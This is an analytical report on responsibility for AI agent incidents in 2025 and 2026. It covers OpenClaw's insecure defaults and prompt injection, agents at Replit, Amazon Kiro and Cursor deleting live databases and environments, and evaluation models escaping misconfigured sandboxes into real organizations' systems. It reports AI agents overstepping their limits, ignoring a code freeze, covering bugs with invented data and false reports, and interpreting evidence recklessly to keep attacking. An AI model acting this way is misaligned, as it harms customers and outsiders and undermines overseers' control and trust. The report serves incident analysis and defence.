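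Attackers can also exploit installations that are not exposed to the internet. One early flaw, CVE-2026-25253, required only that the owner click a malicious link. According to Zheng and colleagues, OpenClaw then sent its access token to the attacker, who could take over the installation and run commands on the owner's computer. An internet scan would not have found most of the computers at risk from this flaw or from prompt injection.

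### What has changed since spring

On 10 March 2026, before the survey, a contributor tightened one login default by making OpenClaw's gateway fail closed when it can't find the password or token that its settings refer to. Zhang and colleagues later recommended turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners would have to opt out, but the September documentation still had it off. If *ClawsBench* described the April default correctly, the rules for running commands on the host have become looser since then.

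In May 2026, OpenClaw assumed on its security page that each gateway had a single trusted operator. By 8 July, it had extended this to a team whose members trust each other. Under the September defaults, an agent outside the sandbox can read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' conversations.

OpenClaw's default session mode suits a couple who share a calendar better than a company. The United Nations University blog post *From laptop to organization* warns that this mode puts all conversations into one context, so one employee's files and API keys can become visible to another. The maintainers recommend running separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. An organization that installs OpenClaw for its staff without reading the trust model could easily miss this.

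### Operators' duties and maintainers' duties

The maintainers hold that whoever runs a gateway is responsible for it. They treat anyone who can log in as a trusted operator, and they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a login, a policy or the sandbox. OpenClaw's security policy calls the project a "labor of love" with no budget to pay people who report flaws. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) page described the software as "both a product and an experiment" and advised owners to run its built-in security audit regularly. The audit looks for common mistakes, such as a gateway without a login, and can fix some of them.

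There is a good case for this position. The contributors give their work away and cannot know whether a particular copy runs on a spare laptop or on a computer with access to a company's bank account. The owner knows this and chose which accounts to connect. The maintainers are also open about the risks, writing that most failures are not exotic and amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

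The opposing view is that published defaults and copied templates determine most outcomes, because few owners will study the settings. Zheng and colleagues note that students and office workers make up a growing share of users and often can't recognize a dangerous configuration. An owner who can't install a Docker image is unlikely to make an informed decision about running without one. Li and colleagues add that the features that made OpenClaw easy for such people, including its messaging interface and broad access to the computer, are also the source of its most serious vulnerabilities.

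Online discussions show that some users do take on the work of securing OpenClaw. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, analyzed more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 about concrete security concerns. One post described an installation with an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox and passwords stored as plain text. The comments under these posts contained 543 pieces of practical advice, including isolation, human approval and narrower permissions. Much of this advice involves replacing OpenClaw's defaults, and people who post about security are probably more careful than most users.

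The defaults also fit poorly with the maintainers' own guidance. The maintainers advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage this could cause, but the defaults do the opposite by letting the assistant run commands with the owner's full rights and without asking for approval. Trusting the owner is a reasonable basis for running her commands, but commands that result from a prompt injection come from someone else.

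Stricter defaults would make OpenClaw harder to use. If the sandbox were on for every session, OpenClaw's tools would stop working on any computer without Docker and the right image. Even with Docker, an assistant with no access to the network or its owner's files couldn't find an invoice for her. Approval prompts need no extra software, but they are awkward for an agent that works while its owner is away. Zhang and colleagues cite an operator who reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approvals and then downgraded.

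As a less disruptive option, the setup program could ask how the owner plans to use OpenClaw and turn on "non-main" for anyone who connects it to group chats. This would protect against strangers in those chats without restricting the owner's conversations, but it would leave the designer's inbox summary exposed. To cover that case, OpenClaw could require approval only when a command reads a credential folder, which would interrupt her far less often than a prompt for every command.

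Volunteers can reasonably decline to review every installation or pay for bug reports, but they can't avoid choosing a default, and it applies to everyone who doesn't change it. The companies that package OpenClaw have an even stronger duty to choose safe defaults because they sell convenience to people who don't want to configure anything. They can also preinstall Docker images or isolate the agent on their own servers, which removes the main practical obstacle to turning the sandbox on by default.

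## Replit and Amazon Kiro: damaged systems and disputed blame

In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised changes to the product within days. Five months later, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an interruption of one of Amazon's cloud services, which Amazon attributed to user error. In both cases the agent had more access than the job needed, and people still disagree about who should have limited it.

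### One database for testing and live data

Replit lets people build and run web applications by describing what they want to an agent, a practice often called vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours using it to build a front end (the part of an app that users see) for a database of business contacts. He posted about the work on X as he went. By 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports.

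Lemkin ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. By 18 July it had run destructive commands against the database and deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a real code freeze impossible, so the order worked only if the model followed it, as with the rules in a CLAUDE.md file. A bigger problem was that Replit apps used the same database for development and live data, so an agent with permission to change test records could also change real ones. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" in its account and answers that it never imagined development and live data would share a database.

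Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration, which suggests that someone set a boundary too wide. SaaStr instead describes an arrangement that Replit gave to all its apps. If SaaStr is right, the customer had no setting to get wrong, and the fault was in the product's design.

Much of the story depends on Lemkin's own account. The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it considers "production" a grand term for a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, used that term himself and confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

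The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, is less useful than either man's. A model produces such an explanation afterward, in response to a question, and it is not a record of what caused the action. The agent also gave Lemkin false information about whether he could recover his data.

### Recovery and Replit's new defaults

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. Soon afterwards, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. All three accounts could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback function himself. The lasting damage seems to have been lost time and confidence.

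Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, and The Stack criticizes Lemkin for believing the agent without checking. That criticism is fair with regard to the recovery, but Lemkin had asked Replit's own assistant about a Replit feature, and Masad acknowledged that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Reading the guide would have spared Lemkin some worry, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

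On 20 July, Masad wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. He also promised automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as in beta. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, since the freeze would end as soon as the user let the agent work again.

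Replit had recognized the risk before the deletion. According to Plushcap's summary of a Replit post on safer vibe coding, the company listed separate databases and an operating-system sandbox to stop the agent from erasing important files among the features it was introducing. The post predates the deletion, because an article by the database company Neon that links to it was online by 12 July 2025. It is unclear whether separate databases were already available to some customers, but they did not protect Lemkin's app by default.

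In a version of Replit's documentation from June 2026 or later, every app works with two databases, and the agent cannot modify the production one. Some gaps remain:

- For most apps, the agent can read live data through a read-only copy. This prevents deletion but does not keep customer records secret from a hijacked agent.
- If the agent deletes a column or table in the development database, the change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.
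- An app may use an outside database whose password the user has stored in Replit. The restriction covers the production database that Replit manages, so it presumably doesn't protect the outside one.
- For apps whose development database is still on Replit's older system, the user has to turn on the production database when publishing.

On the older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy could share live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's promise. A new default can protect new apps quickly, but moving existing apps to it may take much longer.

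### What happened with Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, introduced Kiro, an AI coding tool, in July 2025. The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that Kiro had played a part in an outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter.

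Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use. The published accounts do not explain what the changes were for. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was unavailable for 13 hours. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, by the cloud consultant Quinn (2026), describes Kiro as tearing down and replacing the environment through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds and removes whole sets of cloud resources from a template. Rebuilding from a template can be a sensible repair in a test environment, but in a live one customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

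According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but did not say who had expected narrower permissions or what those would have been.

Amazon and its critics agree that an interruption took place in December, that it affected AWS Cost Explorer, with which customers track their cloud spending, and that the engineer's access was too broad. They disagree about several other points:

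- Duration. The 13 hours come from the newspaper's sources. Amazon called the event brief. Its statements do not explain how staff restored the service.
- Extent. Amazon's public statement describes one service in one of 39 geographic regions, while its statement to The Decoder specifies one of two regions in mainland China. Quinn writes that Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's separate Chinese system.
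- Approval. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Someone may have turned the prompts off, or an engineer may have approved a step without realizing what it would delete.
- A second outage. Amazon employees described another incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial therefore concerns which part of the company had the problem.

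Afterwards, AWS introduced safeguards including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. These change how Amazon's own engineers work. In its statements, the company did not mention any change to Kiro's defaults for customers.

### User error, not AI

In a public statement, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

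Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one. Quinn accused Amazon of damaging its engineers' reputations to protect a product, and noted that peer review requires staff, while Amazon has been laying off thousands of people. The Decoder found it hard to reconcile Amazon's explanation with the fact that the safeguards arrived only after the outage.

Amazon is right that the role mattered. Kiro could delete the live environment only because the engineer's role allowed it. But a misconfigured role doesn't rule out a contribution from the agent, since Kiro chose to do the job by deleting the environment. An engineer might have had the same role for years without considering that option.

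The comparison with manual work also has a weakness. If AWS normally required a second person's approval, as the Financial Times reports, an engineer making the change by hand should have needed an approval that the agent did not. If AWS had no such requirement before December, any engineer with that role could have taken down the service alone. In either case, AWS was responsible for providing the missing safeguard, so "user error" is an incomplete description.

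Amazon could settle part of this dispute by comparing how often changes to live systems cause outages with and without AI tools, allowing for the difficulty of the change. It has the records, but its statements on the outage include no rates. Amazon also sells agents to its cloud customers, which is a reason to want more than its assurance.

Amazon described a later case differently. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon conceded that its systems had allowed this user error to have "broader impact than it should have". The company thus attributed the mistake to a person but accepted responsibility for how far the damage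 spread, and the same description would fit the Kiro outage.

Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice president also wrote to staff in March that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

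### Shared responsibility in the cloud

When Amazon attributes an outage to access controls, it relies on the shared responsibility model, a familiar way of dividing security work in cloud computing. The provider secures the service, including the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures what it does with the service, including its data, passwords and the permissions it grants. The division depends on the product. For example, a customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to update its operating system, while the provider does this for a managed database.

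The division makes sense because a provider can't know whether a folder contains holiday brochures for the public or medical records. The customer therefore has to decide who may open it. A provider responsible for every such decision would have to supervise all its customers. But the division depends on customers knowing which settings they control, understanding what those settings do and being able to change them.

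Amazon's storage service, S3, shows what can happen when many customers get a setting wrong. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and for years security researchers kept finding buckets full of company records that anyone on the internet could read. These exposures were usually judged to be customer error, because S3 had worked as designed. New buckets were private, so someone at the customer had made them public.

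However, it was easy to open a bucket by mistake, because several overlapping kinds of permission could make its contents public. In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a feature that overrides any permission that would expose a bucket. In April 2023 the company turned it on by default for all new buckets, so a single mistaken permission no longer exposes them. The block was already the default for buckets created in Amazon's web console, and the change extended it to buckets created by programs. Customers who want to publish files, for example to run a website, first have to turn it off.

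It is harder to establish how many leaks the change prevented. Buckets that existed before April 2023 kept their settings, so leaks from them are weak evidence about the new default. A fall in leaks would not prove much either, because customers had been getting warnings and could use the optional block for years. The best comparison would be between buckets that programs created shortly before and shortly after the change. Amazon is much better placed to make it than outsiders, who can find some public buckets by guessing names but can't easily tell when a bucket was created or whether its owner meant it to be public.

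The bucket case therefore supports an argument about responsibility better than a claim about results. Customers kept making the same mistake, and Amazon could make it harder for all of them at once. That was reason enough to change the default, without Amazon having to accept blame for its customers' past mistakes. The peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro outage works similarly, since an overly broad role should no longer be enough to bring down a live service.

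### Four questions for an agent incident

Agents fit the shared responsibility model poorly. An agent acts with the customer's permissions, which makes its actions the customer's responsibility, but the tool maker decides its default behavior. In Lemkin's case, the customer was responsible for almost nothing, because Replit had made the database arrangement for him. In the Kiro case, Amazon had both the provider's and the customer's responsibilities, as the maker of the tool and the employer that issued the role.

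Four questions give a more useful division. They concern practical responsibility, while legal liability also depends on contracts and statutes.

| Question | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could foresee the error? | Replit, which was already introducing separate databases. Lemkin had seen the agent misbehave, but says he did not know the database was shared | Amazon. One of its senior employees called the outages "entirely foreseeable" |
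| Who could prevent it most cheaply? | Replit, with one change for all customers | Amazon, with a narrower role or a second reviewer |
| Who knew the setting existed? | Replit. The customer apparently had no setting to change | Whoever managed the role at Amazon. The engineer may not have known how broad it was |
| Did a person approve the act? | No, by Lemkin's account. He had forbidden all changes | Unclear. Engineers let Kiro make changes, but the accounts don't show whether anyone approved the deletion |

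In the Replit case, the answers mostly place responsibility on the company. It knew about the weakness and could fix it centrally, and its customer, Lemkin, had tried to stop the agent. Lemkin still bears some responsibility. He had complained about invented data and false reports the day before he announced the deletion, but he kept working with the same agent. He could have exported the records, about 2,400 of them, to a file in a few minutes. But every Replit customer would have had to take that precaution separately, and only those who suspected that the databases were shared had a strong reason to.

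The party that can most easily fix a problem should not always carry all the blame, because if customers could count on the tool maker to answer for any loss, some would take less care with data that only they know to be valuable. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, and that organizations should apply the controls professional developers already know. Backups are one such control. A company with technical staff can reasonably be expected to keep them, but Replit sells to people without such staff, so it has less reason to assume that its customers will.

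The Kiro case is less certain because the public doesn't know what the engineer saw. If the engineer approved a prompt with a clear warning that Kiro was about to delete the live environment, that would have been a serious mistake. If the prompt showed only a command to update a template, or if a manager had told the team to run Kiro without prompts, the engineer would deserve much less of the blame. The log of prompts and answers would probably resolve this, but Amazon has not released it with its statements.

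Even a clear approval should count for less than the other three answers. Given results like those of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a tool maker or employer can expect many bad approvals. An organization that knows this and still lets one approval take down a live service has accepted the risk on behalf of its customers. The engineer's click may explain how the outage began, but someone else had already decided to let a click have that effect.

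The question about knowledge of the setting also has a limit, because a tool maker can technically satisfy it by mentioning the setting deep in its documentation. Replit's guide to rollbacks was public, but Lemkin still believed the agent. A fairer standard is whether the person would have seen the information in normal use before the damage occurred. A notice that the agent was about to work on live data would have met that standard for Lemkin.

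### A key from a third company

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS was using the agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April, while a report in the AI Incident Database (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was the 24th.

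The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched the project's code and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. In nine seconds, one request with that token deleted the production database and the backups stored with the volume.

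PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data and lost more recent reservations and customer sign-ups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the missing data from off-site backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he says markets safety faster than it delivers it.

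Railway has the weakest case for arguing that the damage was hard to foresee or costly to prevent. It decided what its tokens could do, and this one gave blanket access. The request to delete a volume needed no confirmation and was not limited to the staging environment. A thief with the token could have done the same damage, so narrower tokens would have been worthwhile even if no customer used an agent. Railway has since changed its interface to prevent similar incidents, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*.

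PocketOS left the token in a file that the agent could read, which is the customer's mistake under the shared responsibility model. How serious the mistake was depends on whether the company knew that the token could delete everything, since a developer who believes a token can do only one small job will store it less carefully.

Cursor could not narrow the permissions of a token that Railway had issued, but it could influence whether the agent could use the token without asking. According to reports, nobody approved the deletion, and the agent used a credential it had not been given for the task. Cursor had begun running agents' commands in a sandbox six months earlier, but it is unclear whether the sandbox was on at PocketOS or covered this request. Even if it was on and did cover the request, it would have allowed the deletion if Railway's address was on the allowlist, and a team that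 hosts its software with Railway has a good reason to put it there.

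## The misconfigured security tests of 2026: developer and contractor

Before AI developers release a model, they test how well it can break into computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. They run some of these tests themselves and hire outside firms to run others. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the firm builds a simulated company network, hides a piece of data in it and instructs the model to break in and retrieve the data. The developer switches off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. The boundary around the simulated network is then almost the only protection for people outside the test.

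In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organizations during tests built by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv. The test environments should have been isolated from the internet, but the models reached it. Unlike Lemkin and PocketOS, who had chosen to use an agent, these organizations had nothing to do with the tests.

### How the incidents came to light

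Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a different test through an unknown software flaw and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The disclosures about Irregular's tests then followed over two months:

- 23 July: Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found signs of a problem and stopped all its hacking tests the same day.
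- 24 July: It identified three incidents, the earliest from April.
- 27 July: It notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organizations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.
- 29 July: Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models.
- 30 July: Anthropic made its findings public in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
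- 4 August: OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own incident.
- 5 August: Meta announced that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered an outside service. According to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta learned of this from Irregular.
- 9 September: Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January.
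- 18 September: Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that the Wall Street Journal had reported it first.

Nobody seems to have noticed any of these incidents while they were happening. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and the earliest of the others for about three. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run). The company came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

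In July Anthropic reported that a model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September it gave a more serious account, adding that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### An open connection and a real company's name

Two mistakes contributed to the best-documented incident. The test environment had a working internet connection, and the fictional company the model had to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. Either mistake alone might have been harmless, since the model couldn't have reached the real company without a connection and would have had less reason to look for it if the names had differed.

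Anthropic also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data, and its prompt incorrectly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. That description gave Claude a reason to treat the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

It is still unclear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic calls the cause both a "misconfiguration", which could mean that Irregular meant to close the connection and failed, and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what the test required. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini should not have been able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that were "typically internet-enabled". If that is right, Irregular may have considered an open connection normal while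 its customers assumed a closed one.

Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access can underestimate what a model could do for them. It typically completes thousands of simulations with varying settings in 48 to 72 hours, which makes an unwritten assumption easy to miss.

The two companies also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular mostly discusses the scenario with the shared name, so it may mean only that one. That would leave the open connection in the other tests largely unexplained.

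### How each company assigned responsibility

Meta blamed its contractor most directly, attributing the event to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also described a misconfigured test environment, but promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers. Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had worked with Irregular on the changes to its testing.

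Anthropic accepted the most responsibility. It listed checks that both companies could have made and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement commits Anthropic to repairing its own process, but not to accepting liability for the damage.

Irregular attributed the shared name to human error and conceded that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. It also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests its process left room for misunderstanding.

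| Duty | What the companies have disclosed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the network boundary | Irregular built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access | Whether any written agreement required a closed network |
| Checking the boundary | Anthropic says neither company knew that the connection was open | Who had the job of checking, and whether anyone tried |
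| Watching the runs | Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards | Whether Irregular watched these runs live, and who could stop one |
| Answering to those affected | Anthropic and Google say they informed the organizations their models entered. Irregular says it ensured that affected parties knew | Who pays for any damage |

The last row is especially awkward because Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the same real domain. Its owner may have suffered intrusions by several developers' models, in tests that another company built. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether affected organizations were considering legal action or police had been in touch, and none of them answered.

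Irregular also declined to tell Martin on 7 August whether the problem had affected other customers. It later told Sabin that it had notified all relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google when Martin asked. Irregular published its own account on a Friday, according to CyberScoop, probably 14 August. It wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google did not confirm its incident until five weeks later. A contractor may have good reasons to let customers speak first, such as confidentiality, but the public then learns about an incident only when the customer discloses it or a journalist finds out.

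Irregular bears the main responsibility for the open connection, because it built the environments and could close the connection for all its customers at once. Meta's statement explains the cause fairly but leaves out the developer's part. A developer that supplies a model with reduced safeguards knows that an open boundary could be dangerous, and it can ask for proof that the boundary works. Under the four questions applied to Replit and Kiro, the developers and Irregular share responsibility, and the organizations the models entered bear none.

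In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. It revised this view in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with changes to the evidence available to the model. Claude Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions even when the changes made it clearer that its environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. But it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

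### Why nobody saw it

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Some of those runs may not have had an open connection, so the rate among models that could get online may have been higher. Harmful runs this rare are easy to miss when only a sample is reviewed. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

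Irregular also notes that a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms about its legitimate work too. The harmful actions usually came late, after hundreds of steps.

Both explanations show why reviewers missed the attacks, but not why nobody found the open connection. Anyone could have checked for it before the test by trying to contact a harmless outside address from inside the environment. If the connection was open from the start, one attempt would probably have revealed it, without anyone having to judge the model's behavior.

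Live monitoring could also have helped. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alarm at the first outside connection might have left hours to intervene. Monitoring worked better in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began on 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, which was too late to prevent harm but took days instead of months. According to OpenAI, whose model was also in the test, AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour.

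### Halted tests and new conditions

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Its security work earlier in the year had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, and had resumed both by the time it published the post.

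For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that watches for a model probing the sandbox boundary or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

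Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Run tests in a sandbox with no internet access except to the model's own service, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't solve it may look for one elsewhere.
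- State which targets and actions the exercise includes. Boundaries should be instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside its scope.

For tests that may still need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

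By 9 September Anthropic was calling these practices requirements for partners before they test such models. Neither post gives contract terms, so it is unclear what happens if a partner skips a check, or who compensates an affected outsider. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of runs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck company names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It has promised a white paper on safe testing.

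Verification before each evaluation is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it addresses the original mistake directly and takes little work. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior from these incidents, but it already knew what they had to catch. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that its environment was simulated as true. This supports the design of Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations. That classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

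### What inquiries have established

Most of what the public knows still comes from the companies involved. Anthropic agreed in September to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's November report on Anthropic covered AI's role in speeding up research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. Meta promised a full retrospective in August.

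As of December 2026, there is no clear sign of an official finding on the Irregular tests. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google notified authorities, but not what they did. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, but that request concerned the Hugging Face breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. In October the US administration told AI companies to notify those affected by incidents with their models and to fix the causes. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, relaying Bloomberg, links this instruction to other cases, in which Anthropic's agents had misused government websites. A rule on notification would not be enough to settle how developer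 and contractor should divide their duties.

### What ordinary deployers can learn

Anthropic and Irregular both employ security specialists, and both believed a boundary was in place when it wasn't. A company that uses coding agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the employer of the developer with the failing login test pays a consultant to set up a container for its agents, with no network connection except to the model. The consultant reports that the container is closed, and a manager adds "you have no internet access" to the project's CLAUDE.md file. If the consultant missed a setting, the connection stays open despite that line, and the line may make the agent misjudge what it finds.

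The employer should run a harmless command from inside the container to try to reach an outside address, and confirm that it fails. Someone should repeat this test after every change to the setup. Reading the configuration isn't enough when a tool can fail open, as Claude Code does by default. The agreement with the consultant should name the people who check the boundary, watch the logs and inform outsiders if something goes wrong. They shouldn't rely on outsiders to complain, since the two organizations Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing.

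The comparison has limits because these models were instructed to attack, ran without their usual hacking safeguards and worked for many hours on tasks that reward persistence. The incidents therefore can't show how often a coding agent with an open connection would harm an outsider. The rate is probably far lower than in these tests, and Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

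They also provide little evidence of how often experts get a boundary wrong. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's disclosure that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since reported incidents in Irregular's tests, but these cases are not independent because they involve the same contractor. The misconfigured sandboxes that Anthropic found in its own tests are better evidence that the problem extends beyond Irregular.

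An ordinary deployment can put the company running it at greater risk than these tests posed to Anthropic, because a coding agent often works in the same environment as the company's passwords and source code. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, so the open connection mainly endangered outsiders.

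## Proposals for testing whether a sandbox protects

A buyer can learn little from the word "sandbox" about what a product blocks. Fahmy notes in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that one team uses the word for a Docker container, another for a microVM and a third for a folder mounted as read-only. *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, a page of personal research notes on wal.sh, lists four boundaries the word can refer to: those around the running code, its files, its network connections and the secrets it uses. A vendor can therefore advertise a sandbox that isolates only the running code.

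The software developer Simon Willison complained in May 2026 that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's post on containing Claude as an exception.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. It covers public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, which included a description of sandboxing or virtual machine isolation for nine of them. Most of the nine were developer tools or browser agents. For seven of 13 enterprise platforms, the information described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandbox.

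Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some demos but did not test whether any boundary held. Some of the other 21 agents may run in a sandbox that their makers never mention. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers found outside safety testing of any kind for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

### Seven layers and two scales

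George Fahmy, a developer who works on AI agents, published his taxonomy in March 2026 so that people could compare sandboxes part by part. It has seven layers:

1. Compute isolation: what separates the agent from the host computer.
2. Resource limits: how much processor time, memory and disk space it can use up.
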